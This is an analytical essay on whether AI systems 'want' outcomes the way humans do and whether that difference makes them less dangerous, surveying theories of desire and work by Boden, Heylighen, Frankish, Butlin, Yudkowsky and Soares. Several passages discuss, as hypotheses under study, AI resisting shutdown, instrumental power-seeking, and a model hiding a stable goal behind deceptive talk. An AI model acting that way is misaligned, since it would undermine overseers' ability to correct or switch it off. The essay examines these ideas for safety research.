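# Whether an AI would want outcomes as humans do, and whether the difference makes it less dangerous

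## The question and the argument behind it

A human player who was stopped one move from checkmate would be very disappointed, because she had been looking forward to winning and perhaps to telling people about it. A chess program switched off at the same point is not disappointed, even though it too was steering the game towards a win.

Whether that contrast makes artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people find the contrast reassuring because a machine with no fear of death, no appetite for status and perhaps no feelings at all seems to lack whatever makes ambitious people dangerous. Others reply that a machine can steer towards a harmful outcome without feeling anything, and that human desire contains restraints that a machine may lack.

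In *Robot says: Whatever* (2018), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden takes the comforting view that computers' inability to have "needs, cravings or desires" stands in the way of all-powerful AI. The blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes her as saying that the chess program Stockfish felt no humiliation when a newer program, AlphaZero, trounced it, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

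The unplugged chess program is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it represents only a board, some pieces and the legal moves, not a plug. Its lack of resistance may come from the way it pursues the win, or merely from its inability to take power cuts into account. Human players can have narrow aims too. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a person who cares most about winning the timed game in front of them should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. The scope of the goal limits what that player does, whatever the player feels.

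### Wanting other things, and wanting in another way

The question here is whether an AI's desires would work differently from a human's, in what drives them and what limits them. People often confuse this with whether an AI would want different things from humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example of a superintelligent machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips concerns what a machine wants.

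What someone wants can vary independently of how they want it. A man who longs for rare stamps wants something different from a man who longs for rare paperclips, but he wants it in the same way. When a human and a chess program both play for mate, they want the same thing in different ways, if the program can be said to want anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the example of curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). People investigate things because they feel curious. They also enjoy it and tend to approve of enjoying it, so knowledge becomes an end in itself. A machine could investigate just as thoroughly because information is useful, without any of these feelings or values.

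*AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a personal blog post, merges the question of how an AI would want things with the question of what it would want. It says that even an AI with goals of its own would not want things quite as a person wants them, and that this "offers us some hope". It then guesses that the AI would want to preserve the variety of species and, after that, the variety of human cultures. The post doesn't explain how the second claim follows from the first. An AI that lacked human longing, or felt nothing at all, could as easily aim at something dreadful, so the claim that a different way of wanting is a reason for hope still needs an argument.

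Whether an AI has moral status is also a separate question. Boden (2017), in *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, considers separately whether people should accept a human-level AI into their moral community. A hen can suffer but is harmless, and a system that felt nothing might still kill people. Evidence about whether machines feel is relevant to danger only if feeling is part of what makes an agent dangerous.

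### The argument for hope

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Powerful agents are dangerous because of some feature of human desire.
2. AI pursues its goals without that feature.
3. So AI lacks that danger.

Versions of this argument are common. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI software to extract the reasoning about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic. Six optimistic chains of reasoning relied on the idea that AI, "being designed rather than evolved", lacks the drives that would motivate such harm. Ten relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

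Premise 1 leaves a blank where the feature goes, and human desire offers many ways to fill it. The essay *human wanting* lists wants as different as a built-in desire for salt, a freely chosen devotion to a person or an art, and social norms copied from other people. Five features matter most in the debate:

- Feeling: people long for what they want, enjoy getting near it and dread losing it.
- Evolved drives: natural selection gave animals, humans included, urges to survive, compete and dominate.
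- Satiation: many human appetites fade once a person has had enough.
- Social approval: people want others to think well of them, even others who are not in the room.
- Judging one's own desires: a smoker can want a cigarette and want not to want it.

Optimists mostly argue that human wants come from evolved drives, which machines lack. In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, and several gave nearly the same answer. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" and attributed the megalomania of despots to natural selection working on one species of primate. Slingerland (2015), in *Machines Aren't Thinking "About" Anything*, compared AI to a very powerful screwdriver, which nobody expects to overthrow its owner. In *Machines That Can Think Will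 Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) wrote that computers do not mind being switched off, but that machines might become self-interested if they had to compete for electricity or fuel and could alter their own behaviour. That exception is large, because it makes the reassurance depend on how people build and use the machines.

The fullest recent version of the argument comes from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that value and drive come from a living thing's need to keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself to stay alive. An AI system instead produces answers for other people. If the electricity failed, it would "just stop functioning" and do nothing to get the power back. Users and developers also select AI for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks pushes it towards flattery and away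 from domination.

Premise 2 has a strong and a moderate form. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow holds the strong form. In *Computers Don't Want*, Fortnow (2025) argues that a computer "does not have wants or desires, all it does is follow its instructions", and that any appearance of pursuing a goal is a product of its training. In the moderate form, which is easier to defend, the machine does pursue goals, but not in the way humans do. A good chess program reaches checkmate from a great many positions against an opponent who is trying to stop it. One can call this wanting in the behavioural sense, which means reliably bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever happens inside. Anyone who holds the strong form has to explain why wanting in this sense does not count.

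If the chosen feature is one of several causes of danger, its absence removes only the harm it would have caused. Arsenic, for example, is dangerous even though it lacks the malice that makes a poisoner dangerous. To conclude that an AI's goals pose no danger at all, an optimist needs a stronger version of premise 1, that nothing lacking the feature can be dangerous in the relevant way. Even then, the conclusion would not cover people who use AI to do harm, a risk that both Fortnow and Slingerland take more seriously than machine ambition.

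### Two counter-arguments

The argument from effectiveness attacks premise 1. It holds that harm comes from outcomes, and that a system that reliably brings them about, even against resistance, can bring about bad ones whether or not it longs for them. *meh bots* (2018), an early objection to Boden along these lines, granted that no computer of the time had anything quite like human motivation, but complained that she had not shown why human motives are special. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* that AIs will act as though they want things because "want-like behavior helps with winning". In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* they also reject the idea that an AI would turn on people out of resentment at unpaid work, because one cannot simply assume that it has humanlike emotions.

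The argument relies on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is pursued for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is pursued because it helps to achieve something else. For someone saving money for a holiday, the holiday (or the pleasure of it) is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The agents scored points only for hiding or finding one another, but the hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to get past the barriers with ramps. Controlling the blocks was useful to the hiders only as a means of hiding. The result is modest, since trial and error could have produced this behaviour without any agent reasoning its way to it. The larger claim is instrumental convergence,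 the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this thesis fail.

The strength of the argument from effectiveness also depends on the system. Grace observes that systems can pursue goals to different degrees. A machine might keep a house tidy using a huge number of fixed reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to do it. The danger grows as a system becomes more like what AI safety writers call a consequentialist agent, which chooses its actions based on the outcomes it expects from them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith worries most about strange motives in consequentialist agents whose goals reach far into the future, and he would rather people did not build such agents.

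The argument from missing restraints is that even if evolved drives make people dangerous and AI lacks them, AI may also lack the parts of human desire that make people safe to live with. People stop wanting more once they have enough, care what their neighbours would think, and sometimes stop themselves when they notice they want something shameful. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the brain and AI safety, focuses on social approval in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He proposes that the human brain contains a signal, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes people feel good or bad according to what they think others would feel about them. He expects a powerful AI without something like it to treat people like any other mechanism in its surroundings.

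According to Byrnes, the approval signal produces both pride in following rules and the pursuit of credit and status, a pursuit optimists are glad machines lack. Because the same feature of desire can both restrain a person and make them dangerous, a list of the features a machine lacks does not show whether it is safer unless we also know what each feature does in people.

These disputes call for different tests. Premise 2 depends on what desire is and which machines have it, which the report discusses next and returns to with the studies of current AI systems. The report tests premise 1 against the argument from effectiveness twice, once with feeling in the blank and once with evolved drives. It then turns to the argument from missing restraints, which involves satiation, approval and self-judgement, and raises the practical problem of which kind of motivation engineers should try to build.

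### How a machine comes to have goals

Engineers can get a machine to pursue something in more than one way, and the method affects how human the result is likely to be. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. A chess program might play against itself, score one point for a win and none for a loss, and adjust its settings after each game to make the moves that led to wins more likely. The reward is a number in a calculation, and the program need not enjoy it. AlphaZero learned chess without data or advice about how humans play, so its style of play did not come from human examples.

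In imitation learning, engineers train a system to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. If they show a program a million chess positions, each with the move that a strong human chose, it learns to choose moves as those players did, including their common mistakes.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to imitate human writing by predicting the next word in billions of texts. Given "the cat sat on the", for example, it learns to rate "mat" as a likely next word. Heylighen explains that each time a prediction comes close to the real continuation, training strengthens the connections that produced it. The developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to people's judgements of its answers. A language agent is a language model equipped with memory, tools and a task so that it can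 act. An agent asked to book the cheapest train to Leeds might search the timetables, fill in a form and look for another seller if the first website fails.

This mixed training makes premise 2 hard to settle for the systems people now use. Heylighen's argument requires language models to differ from people in their drives but resemble them in their values, which he says they absorb from the text they learn from. But that text is also full of rivalry, ambition and fear of death. He answers that a model acquires such preferences only from outside, with no bodily need to give them force. That may be right, but then a model's learned kindness would have as little force as its learned ambition.

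Byrnes reports the reverse of this dispute. Language models behave to some extent as if they cared about approval, which is unsurprising because imitation has shaped them so heavily, and many people take hope from this. Pessimists answer that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to become human-level general AI. If imitation does give models human motives more or less intact, premise 2 of the argument for hope no longer holds. The argument from missing restraints also loses its basis, because the models would have acquired the restraints along with the rest.

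## What counts as a desire, and which machines have one

A desire normally comes as a bundle of tendencies to act, feel and think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She usually makes herself some when she wants it. Until she does, she feels an urge to, enjoys the thought of tea, keeps coming back to it and thinks that tea would be a good idea. Because people usually have all of these tendencies together, they can talk about wanting without deciding which of them are the desire and which only accompany it.

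A machine can have some features of human desire without the others. A program can work towards an outcome without enjoying it, or learn from a reward without judging anything to be good. Whether it wants the outcome depends on which features are essential to desire, and philosophers have based a theory on nearly every one.

### Five theories of desire

The most widely held theory of desire is action-based. In its simplest form, it holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A disposition is enough, so the theory covers people who don't act on their desires. Janet craves a mango but can't face the walk to the shop, and she still counts as wanting one because she would get it if that were easier. This is close to what Soares calls wanting in the "behaviorist" sense. The usual objection is that the theory counts too many things as desires. For example, a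 woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to.

Most defenders therefore bring in belief, and say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This handles the stutter, but the philosopher Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this version too. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the belief makes her serve that way. She does what she believes will produce a double fault, though she doesn't want one. Some philosophers answer that a desire must have the function of producing action, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and that her nervous belief has no such function. The theory also has trouble explaining desires that no action could serve, such as the wish never to have been born.

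On the pleasure-based theory, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. Galen Strawson, who defends the theory, imagines people whose brain injuries have removed every disposition to act but who would still be pleased by some things and upset by others. Such people seem to have desires. Critics reply that this confuses desire with one of its effects, since people are typically pleased because they got what they wanted.

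The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated pleasure from motivation in rats. He measured pleasure by their facial reactions to tastes delivered through a tube, so the rats didn't have to seek anything out. Rats lick their lips at a sweet solution, much as human babies do, and gape at a bitter one. Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) gave rats a toxin that destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward system. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved beside it if they hadn't been fed, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In an earlier experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, electrical stimulation of the brain made rats eat more without making them lick their lips more. Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because he doesn't mean either word to imply a conscious feeling.

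The pleasure theory is compatible with the rat experiments, because a defender can treat the rats like Strawson's patients and say they still desired sugar but had lost the drive to act on it. But then desire is no longer what sends a rat to its food. So "wanting" matters more than "liking" to someone worried about what an agent will do, at least in mammals, the only animals these experiments cover.

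A good-based theory links desire to value. Socrates may have held that to want something is to believe it good. David Lewis found a technical problem with this view. In standard decision theory, how much you want an option depends on how things would be if you took it, so learning only that you will take it should not change how much you want it. Suppose that how much you want to go to a meeting equals how probable you think it is that going is good. Then learning that you will go must never change that probability, whatever else you have learned.

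That requirement fails in a simple case. You think it 50% likely that you will go and, independently, 50% likely that going is good. You then learn only that at least one of the two is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, so the probability that going is good rises to two thirds. But among the remaining cases in which you go, it is still one half. Learning that you will go would then make you want to go less, which is inconsistent with decision theory.

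Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the problem by replacing the belief with an appearance. On their view, to desire something is for it to appear good to you. You can believe that a trip to the dentist is good without its appearing so. This version has trouble with animals, because rats want to get away from cats but hardly seem able to represent anything as good.

Timothy Schroeder argues that the brain's reward system underlies the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts that go with desire, and that its output drives a kind of unconscious learning. On his reward-based theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive that learning. For example, a creature wants sunshine if seeing sunshine triggers the signal that strengthens the habits that led to it. Carolyn Morillo had earlier concluded from the same brain system that dopamine release is pleasure, which would make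 desire a matter of pleasure. Berridge's rats are evidence against her view, because they still licked their lips at sweet tastes after losing most of their dopamine.

The standard objection to Schroeder's theory is that it allows for very odd creatures, such as one that wants sunny days without feeling good about sun or bad about cloud, and without being moved to do anything about the weather. Schroeder can answer that desire is a natural kind, like water, so scientists may discover that its real nature is surprising. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on AI, raises a different objection in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017). He argues that a good theory should separate desires sharply from basic drives such as the drive for food, and that his own theory does this better than Schroeder's.

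According to Daniel Dennett's interpretationist theory, a thing really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. The theory does not look for a particular inner state. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains that Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is to work it out from physics. The second is to assume that the thing will do what it is designed to do. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act rationally on that. For example, if an animal is dehydrated and can see a pool, you expect it to walk to the pool.

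Dennett has two replies to the obvious worry that thermostats would count as having desires. The first is that the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires, is justified only when it predicts what simpler methods cannot. The second is that nobody should credit a system with richer thoughts than its behaviour shows. A thermostat cannot tell a room from a boiler, so at most it believes that "the something is too something".

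A skilfully worked marionette poses a different problem, because it behaves as if it had desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, describes a rule that Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose to exclude such cases. Under this rule, a thing has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. The puppeteer's plans explain each of the marionette's movements, whereas no designer's plans explain each sentence a chatbot writes.

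### Three machines

We can apply these theories to a chess engine, a maze-running program and a language agent. The chess engine searches possible moves and plays the one that leads to the positions it scores highest. Its settings stay fixed during the game. The maze-running program is a simple reinforcement-learning agent. It gets a point whenever it reaches the exit, and it keeps adjusting itself to get there sooner.

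The language agent comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each of its 25 characters had a written life story, a file of memories and a language model to plan its day. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reports that this agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the plan.

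| Theory | Chess engine | Maze-runner | Party planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | Yes, if its search counts as belief | Yes, if its learned responses count as belief | Yes |
| Pleasure-based | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel |
| Good-based | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Reward-based | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Interpretationist | Yes | Only if simpler methods predict it less well | Yes |

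On the action-based theory, whether simpler machines have desires depends on how much a belief requires. Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus, define belief by its part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on these accounts, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent can have beliefs, provided that it responds to changes around it in ways that further its goals. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, but that those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons. AlphaZero looks ahead in this way, unlike a maze-runner that has only learned to turn left at red walls.

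Under the pleasure theory, each of the three machines has desires only if it can feel pleasure. It is an open question whether any machine feels, and the maze-runner's points are not evidence of pleasure.

The chess engine gives some positions higher scores than others, but that is hardly enough to make a position appear good to it if a rat fleeing a cat does not represent safety as good. The party planner is harder to judge because it can write "the party is a good idea" in its memory file, and whether that amounts to a belief is disputed.

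On Schroeder's theory, the maze-runner has a desire, although it is the simplest of the three machines, because reaching the exit drives its learning. The chess engine and the party planner don't qualify. The chess engine learns nothing while it plays, and the settings of the party planner's language model stay fixed while the agent runs. The agent adds to its memories and revises its plans, but no reward signal strengthens anything when a guest accepts an invitation.

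Dennett often used the chess engine as an example. The only practical way to play against one is to ask whether it wants your bishop or thinks it should bring its queen out early. A small maze-runner may be different, since someone who knows how its learning rule works might predict its behaviour just as well without mentioning desires.

The claim that the chess engine "does not really want to win" is false on the action-based and interpretationist theories and true on Schroeder's. It is also true on the pleasure theory if the engine feels nothing. Fortnow's claim that computers do not want anything is therefore defensible on some theories of desire, but the engine plays the same moves whichever theory is correct.

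### Do language models want anything?

Unlike the party planner, a chatbot usually has no file stating its goal, so anyone who credits it with desires must find them in its behaviour or its inner workings. Goldstein and Levinstein look at both in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They ask whether language models have what philosophers call a folk psychology, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of the kind people use to explain one another. They argue that nearly every theory explains these in terms of inner representations of the world and dispositions to act. They conclude that language models have the representations, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions.

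Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. This is good evidence that a system trained to predict sequences can build a representation of what they describe, but it is not evidence of desire, because the model had learned to produce legal moves, and a player can do that without trying to win.

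Coding agents give better evidence of goals. They break a large task into smaller ones, write and repair code across several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. We can naturally explain this behavior by what the agent wants and what it believes about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for caution. The user sets the goal, and each session starts from a blank slate. According to the philosopher Raphaël Millière, current training methods also produce shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt, so an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork from different stages of training.

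The first two reasons are weak. A solicitor who fights hard for a client also takes her goal from somebody else, and engineers can give a blank-slate model a memory, as the memory files in Smallville show. The patchwork is a more serious problem, and so is the related fact that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sensitivity perhaps the greatest threat to the idea that language models have desires. If a person's choice between a quiet life and a risky one depended on how a friend worded the question, it would be hard to say which they wanted.

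They offer two possible replies. One is that every conversation creates a new agent, so the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. The other is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, behind its varied statements, and sometimes says things it does not believe in order to serve that goal. On either reply, language models have desires, but the implications for danger are very different. Desires that vanish at the end of a conversation leave little room for long-term schemes, whereas a stable goal behind changeable talk is what worries people about deceptive AI. Only tests of how stable a model's preferences are, described in a later section, can help decide between the two replies.

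Frankish tries to be as generous to language models as possible, so he adopts Dennett's approach, which requires no particular inner machinery. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town a fan called Sally should visit to see where her favourite author married. The answers were all consistent with one another. The best way to predict them is to assume that ChatGPT believed Balzac had married in Berdychiv, so on Dennett's theory it did believe this.

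Beliefs alone do not make people speak, though; they also have to want something, such as to inform, warn, comfort or persuade someone. Under the intentional stance, we credit a system with the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish argues that a language model has no needs. It does not have to keep itself alive, reproduce or get on with neighbours, so informing you does it no good. This leads him into a dilemma. If we credit the model with a desire to communicate, we invent a desire it has no use for, but if we refuse, its speech seems to have no motive and we lose the interpretation that predicted its answers so well.

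Frankish resolves this problem by comparing the chatbot with a chess computer. A chess computer does not play for the thrill or to pass the time, and the simplest motive to attribute to it is a desire to play chess. Similarly, he argues, a language model wants to play the "chat game", a game for one player in which text arrives from an unknown source and the player must produce a reply that would be cooperative by human standards. The reply should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless the instructions change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction. When ChatGPT names Berdychiv, it is making a good move in this game rather than trying to tell the user something. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because they have a great many beliefs but only one desire.

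Frankish acknowledges that someone could say people, too, are only playing the chat game. He answers that human speech is connected to many other kinds of behaviour, and that we need to attribute many more desires to people to make sense of it all. A woman who says she is cold, for example, also shuts the window. This answer distinguishes people from a chatbot that only talks, but it distinguishes them less clearly from a coding agent, which says that a test is failing and then rewrites the file. Assuming that the agent wants the test to pass helps us predict what it will do next. By Frankish's own standard, that would be a reason to credit it with a second desire.

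### Goals that are not desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are a stronger case for machine desire than the models inside them. They begin with Jerry Fodor's demanding theory, which holds that beliefs and desires must be inner states that have meaning, cause behaviour and mostly do what common sense expects of them. The party planner seems to meet this standard, because its goal was an English sentence in a file and that sentence shaped what it did all day. Fodor also thought that minds use an inner "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that for these agents that language is English. They argue that an agent that meets Fodor's strict standard will also meet the looser ones of Dennett and the action-based theorists.

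The pleasure theory is the exception, and they accept that language agents have no desires on that theory if the agents are not conscious. But they think the theory is wrong. Someone might act purely out of duty, with no pleasure in it, and still want to do it. And if aliens landed, people could plausibly tell that the aliens had beliefs and desires without being sure they were conscious.

Butlin replied to an earlier version of this argument in *The agency in language agents*. According to the summary by Sorbonne Université, he first asks whether language agents are agents, since they choose what to do by using a model of human text to predict what comes next. He counts something as an agent if information about its goals can change it in ways that make it better at reaching them over several steps. A plain language model is a borderline case on this test. The Smallville characters pass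 because they can use their memories and reflections to choose more useful actions. Butlin also grants that their goals are more explicit than those of many animals.

He argues that having a goal is not the same as having a desire. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds switched off. Radioman does not want to hear music or news. He sees nothing good in a radio being on, and the urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. The urge combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire would, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios.

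Butlin draws two further conditions from the case. First, a desire must feed into practical reasoning, in which actions count as successes or failures according to whether they serve the agent's ends. Only research on the inner workings of a model trained to predict words can settle whether it has learned to reason this way or only to imitate people who do. The second condition concerns how desires arise and change. Human desires grow out of shared rewards, fade when the activity disappoints and give way when they clash with other desires, so over time they tend to form a coherent set. The Smallville characters got their goals from their designers. The characters reflected on their memories, but no such process reshaped their goals, so Butlin concludes that they probably had no desires.

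Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a possible answer, though they developed it for a question about wellbeing. They borrow the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being genuinely attracted to something and merely being driven to do it, as an addict may be. They suggest that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the urge came from reasoning about how to further the agent's goals as a whole. The party planner's decision to knock on a neighbour's door came from such reasoning. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises a possibility less welcome to them, that genuine desires might require experience even if desires in general do not.

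This dispute is mostly about whether it matters, for the agent's own sake, that it gets what it is after. But an urge can be dangerous even if the agent sees no value in acting on it. Radioman turns on radios despite seeing no value in it, and if he turned on chemical plants instead, knowing this would not make anyone feel safer.

Butlin's condition about how desires change is more relevant to safety. An ordinary person who took up turning on radios would get bored and stop. An agent whose goals never respond to experience in this way might continue. If Butlin is right about the Smallville characters, part of what they lack is something that makes human desires easier to live with.

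In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT understanding a question and answering it, and argue that these imply a whole network of mental states, including desires. They have little patience for lists of what machines lack, and they object when sceptics go from saying that a system is something to saying that it is just that thing. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. The same objection applies to Fortnow's remark that all a computer does is follow its instructions. A computer may do that and also want things, unless something shows that the two are incompatible.

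Cappelen and Dever discuss the sceptical argument that desire requires pleasure, and that language models have no desires because they feel no pleasure. They reply that the argument can be reversed. If language models evidently have desires, and desire requires pleasure, then language models have pleasure too. Some would object that pleasure is a sensation. Cappelen and Dever answer with the case of a professor who takes great pleasure in how keenly her students discuss the readings, which is not a bodily sensation like that of a warm bath. They say that someone who refuses to count this as real pleasure has too human-centred an idea of pleasure.

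The example shows that a pleasure need not be a tingle or a taste, but the professor presumably still feels pleased, so it does not show that a pleasure can go unfelt. Reversing the argument also works only for someone who already accepts that ChatGPT has desires, which the sceptic denies. Their reply does show that the sceptic needs independent evidence that language models feel no pleasure.

### Caring that comes from the parts

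Some thinkers hold that only something that has to keep itself going can really care about anything, so they think it is a mistake to start with files and predictions. Heylighen's argument in the previous section was of this kind, and Frankish relies on a similar idea when he denies that language models have needs.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon gives one of the most ambitious versions in his book *Incomplete Nature*. He argues that the simplest thing that could have a purpose is a pair of processes that keep each other going, when each would stop on its own. His example is a set of chemicals that speed up one another's production and give off a by-product that forms a shell, which stops them from drifting apart. Unlike a rock, which lasts only because it is hard to break, this system lasts because of what its parts do. Deacon thinks that richer purposes can develop, layer upon layer,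 from beginnings like these.

Dennett had readily credited chess computers with desires, but late in life he came to take seriously the idea that a real mind may need parts that themselves have simple forms of caring, as living cells arguably do. *questioning computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces this change to his review of Deacon's book.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, tries to turn this suggestion into a theory. A homunculus is a "little man" inside the head, and the theory holds that a system's complex desires about the world must consist of simpler desires in its parts. One argument for it compares a company with a volunteer club. A company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a club's aims shift when members join or leave, because those aims are a compromise among what its members want. The abstract takes this sort of integration,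 in which the goals of the whole depend on what its parts want, to be a mark of a real mind.

The other argument is about how hard a system is to fool. Someone could satisfy a company's desire for profit, in a sense, by typing false numbers into a spreadsheet. To fool a club, they would have to fool each member about something different, so the club's goals are tied more firmly to the world. By this measure AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has a rich model of the game but a very thin goal, and language models may be similar. The theory doesn't require living tissue, so engineers could in principle build a machine from parts that care, though it would look very different from current systems.

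The abstract then draws a conclusion about safety, which goes roughly like this:

1. AlphaGo and perhaps language models have no parts that care, so they are indifferent to their goals.
2. A system that is indifferent to its goals is less likely to fight for them.
3. So people can shut such a system down more safely.

The argument uses "indifferent" first to describe how a system is built and then to describe how it will behave. It therefore depends on a further premise, that indifference in the first sense predicts indifference in the second. AlphaGo is weak evidence for this premise. It has no parts that care, yet it played strong moves against its opponents' attempts to stop it winning. It did not resist being switched off, but that tells us little, for the same reason as with the unplugged chess program. A fair test would compare two systems that were equally capable and equally aware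 of the switch, only one of which had parts that care.

The comparison between companies and clubs even suggests the reverse. A company can replace every employee and still pursue profit, while a club may fold or drift into doing something else when a few keen members move away. If parts that care make a goal harder to fake but easier to change, a machine without such parts could be harder to divert from its goal.

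The inference still has some merit. A living body protects itself in ways that nobody plans, as when skin heals or a hand jerks back from a flame. A machine without caring parts would lack this sort of resistance, and any resistance it did show would have to come from its training or its plans. That removes one source of trouble, though perhaps not the one that most worries people in AI safety.

Frankish takes much the same view of language models and finds it alarming. He argues that because they have no interests, we can't get them to behave by appealing to their interests, as we do with one another. He expects that we will have to rely on intrusive control of the people who build and use them. He would prefer social robots with needs of their own, which could learn to control themselves. *Desire homuncularism* presumably implies that such robots would be more likely to fight for their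 goals.

### Differences of kind and differences of degree

The argument for optimism requires a difference in kind between how machines and people want things. If machines merely wanted things less than we do, a better machine might want them as much as we do.

Two desires differ in kind when a feature that drives or limits one is missing from the other, or when something quite different serves the same function. They differ in degree when both have the feature but one has more of it. A chess engine that can force checkmate from a thousand positions differs only in degree from one that can do it from a million. If neither engine feels anything, both differ in kind from a player who enjoys winning, because no amount of skill at chess constitutes enjoyment.

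A difference in kind need not last. The party planner's language model did not learn from reward while the agent ran, as people do while they act, but engineers could add such learning to a later version. Even a clear difference in one feature may not settle whether a machine has desires. Some philosophers think that having a desire means having enough of the features that usually go with desire, none of which is essential. On this view, a machine that acts, plans and attends but does not feel might be a borderline case. Eric Schwitzgebel says something similar about creatures that have only part of what normally goes with belief. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, likewise holds that different kinds of sophistication in how a system handles representations produce "different degrees or varieties" of goal-directedness.

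For the argument about danger, whether an agent with only some features of human desire counts as having desires matters less than whether the missing features would have changed what it did. Sometimes they would have. A person who no longer enjoys winning may give up chess, while an engine that never enjoyed winning will keep playing the same way.

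## How a machine can pursue an outcome without feeling any want

A chess engine can play well without enjoying it, but chess is a narrow task with fixed rules. Opening a factory or developing a drug takes months of persistence, and people persist through setbacks partly because they care how things turn out. If that persistence required feeling, an unfeeling machine would be too easy to stop to be dangerous in its own right, and the argument that AI is less dangerous because it lacks feelings would succeed.

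### Coming back to the target

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares replied to people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much and wondered why anyone who had predicted goal-seeking machines had not changed their mind. Soares answered that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels full of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

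Soares uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense, to mean bringing about an outcome despite obstacles, and illustrates it with an example borrowed from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, even without knowing how it worked. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word the same way in their book, and add in *Resources for Chapter 3* that such an AI may or may not also have humanlike feelings.

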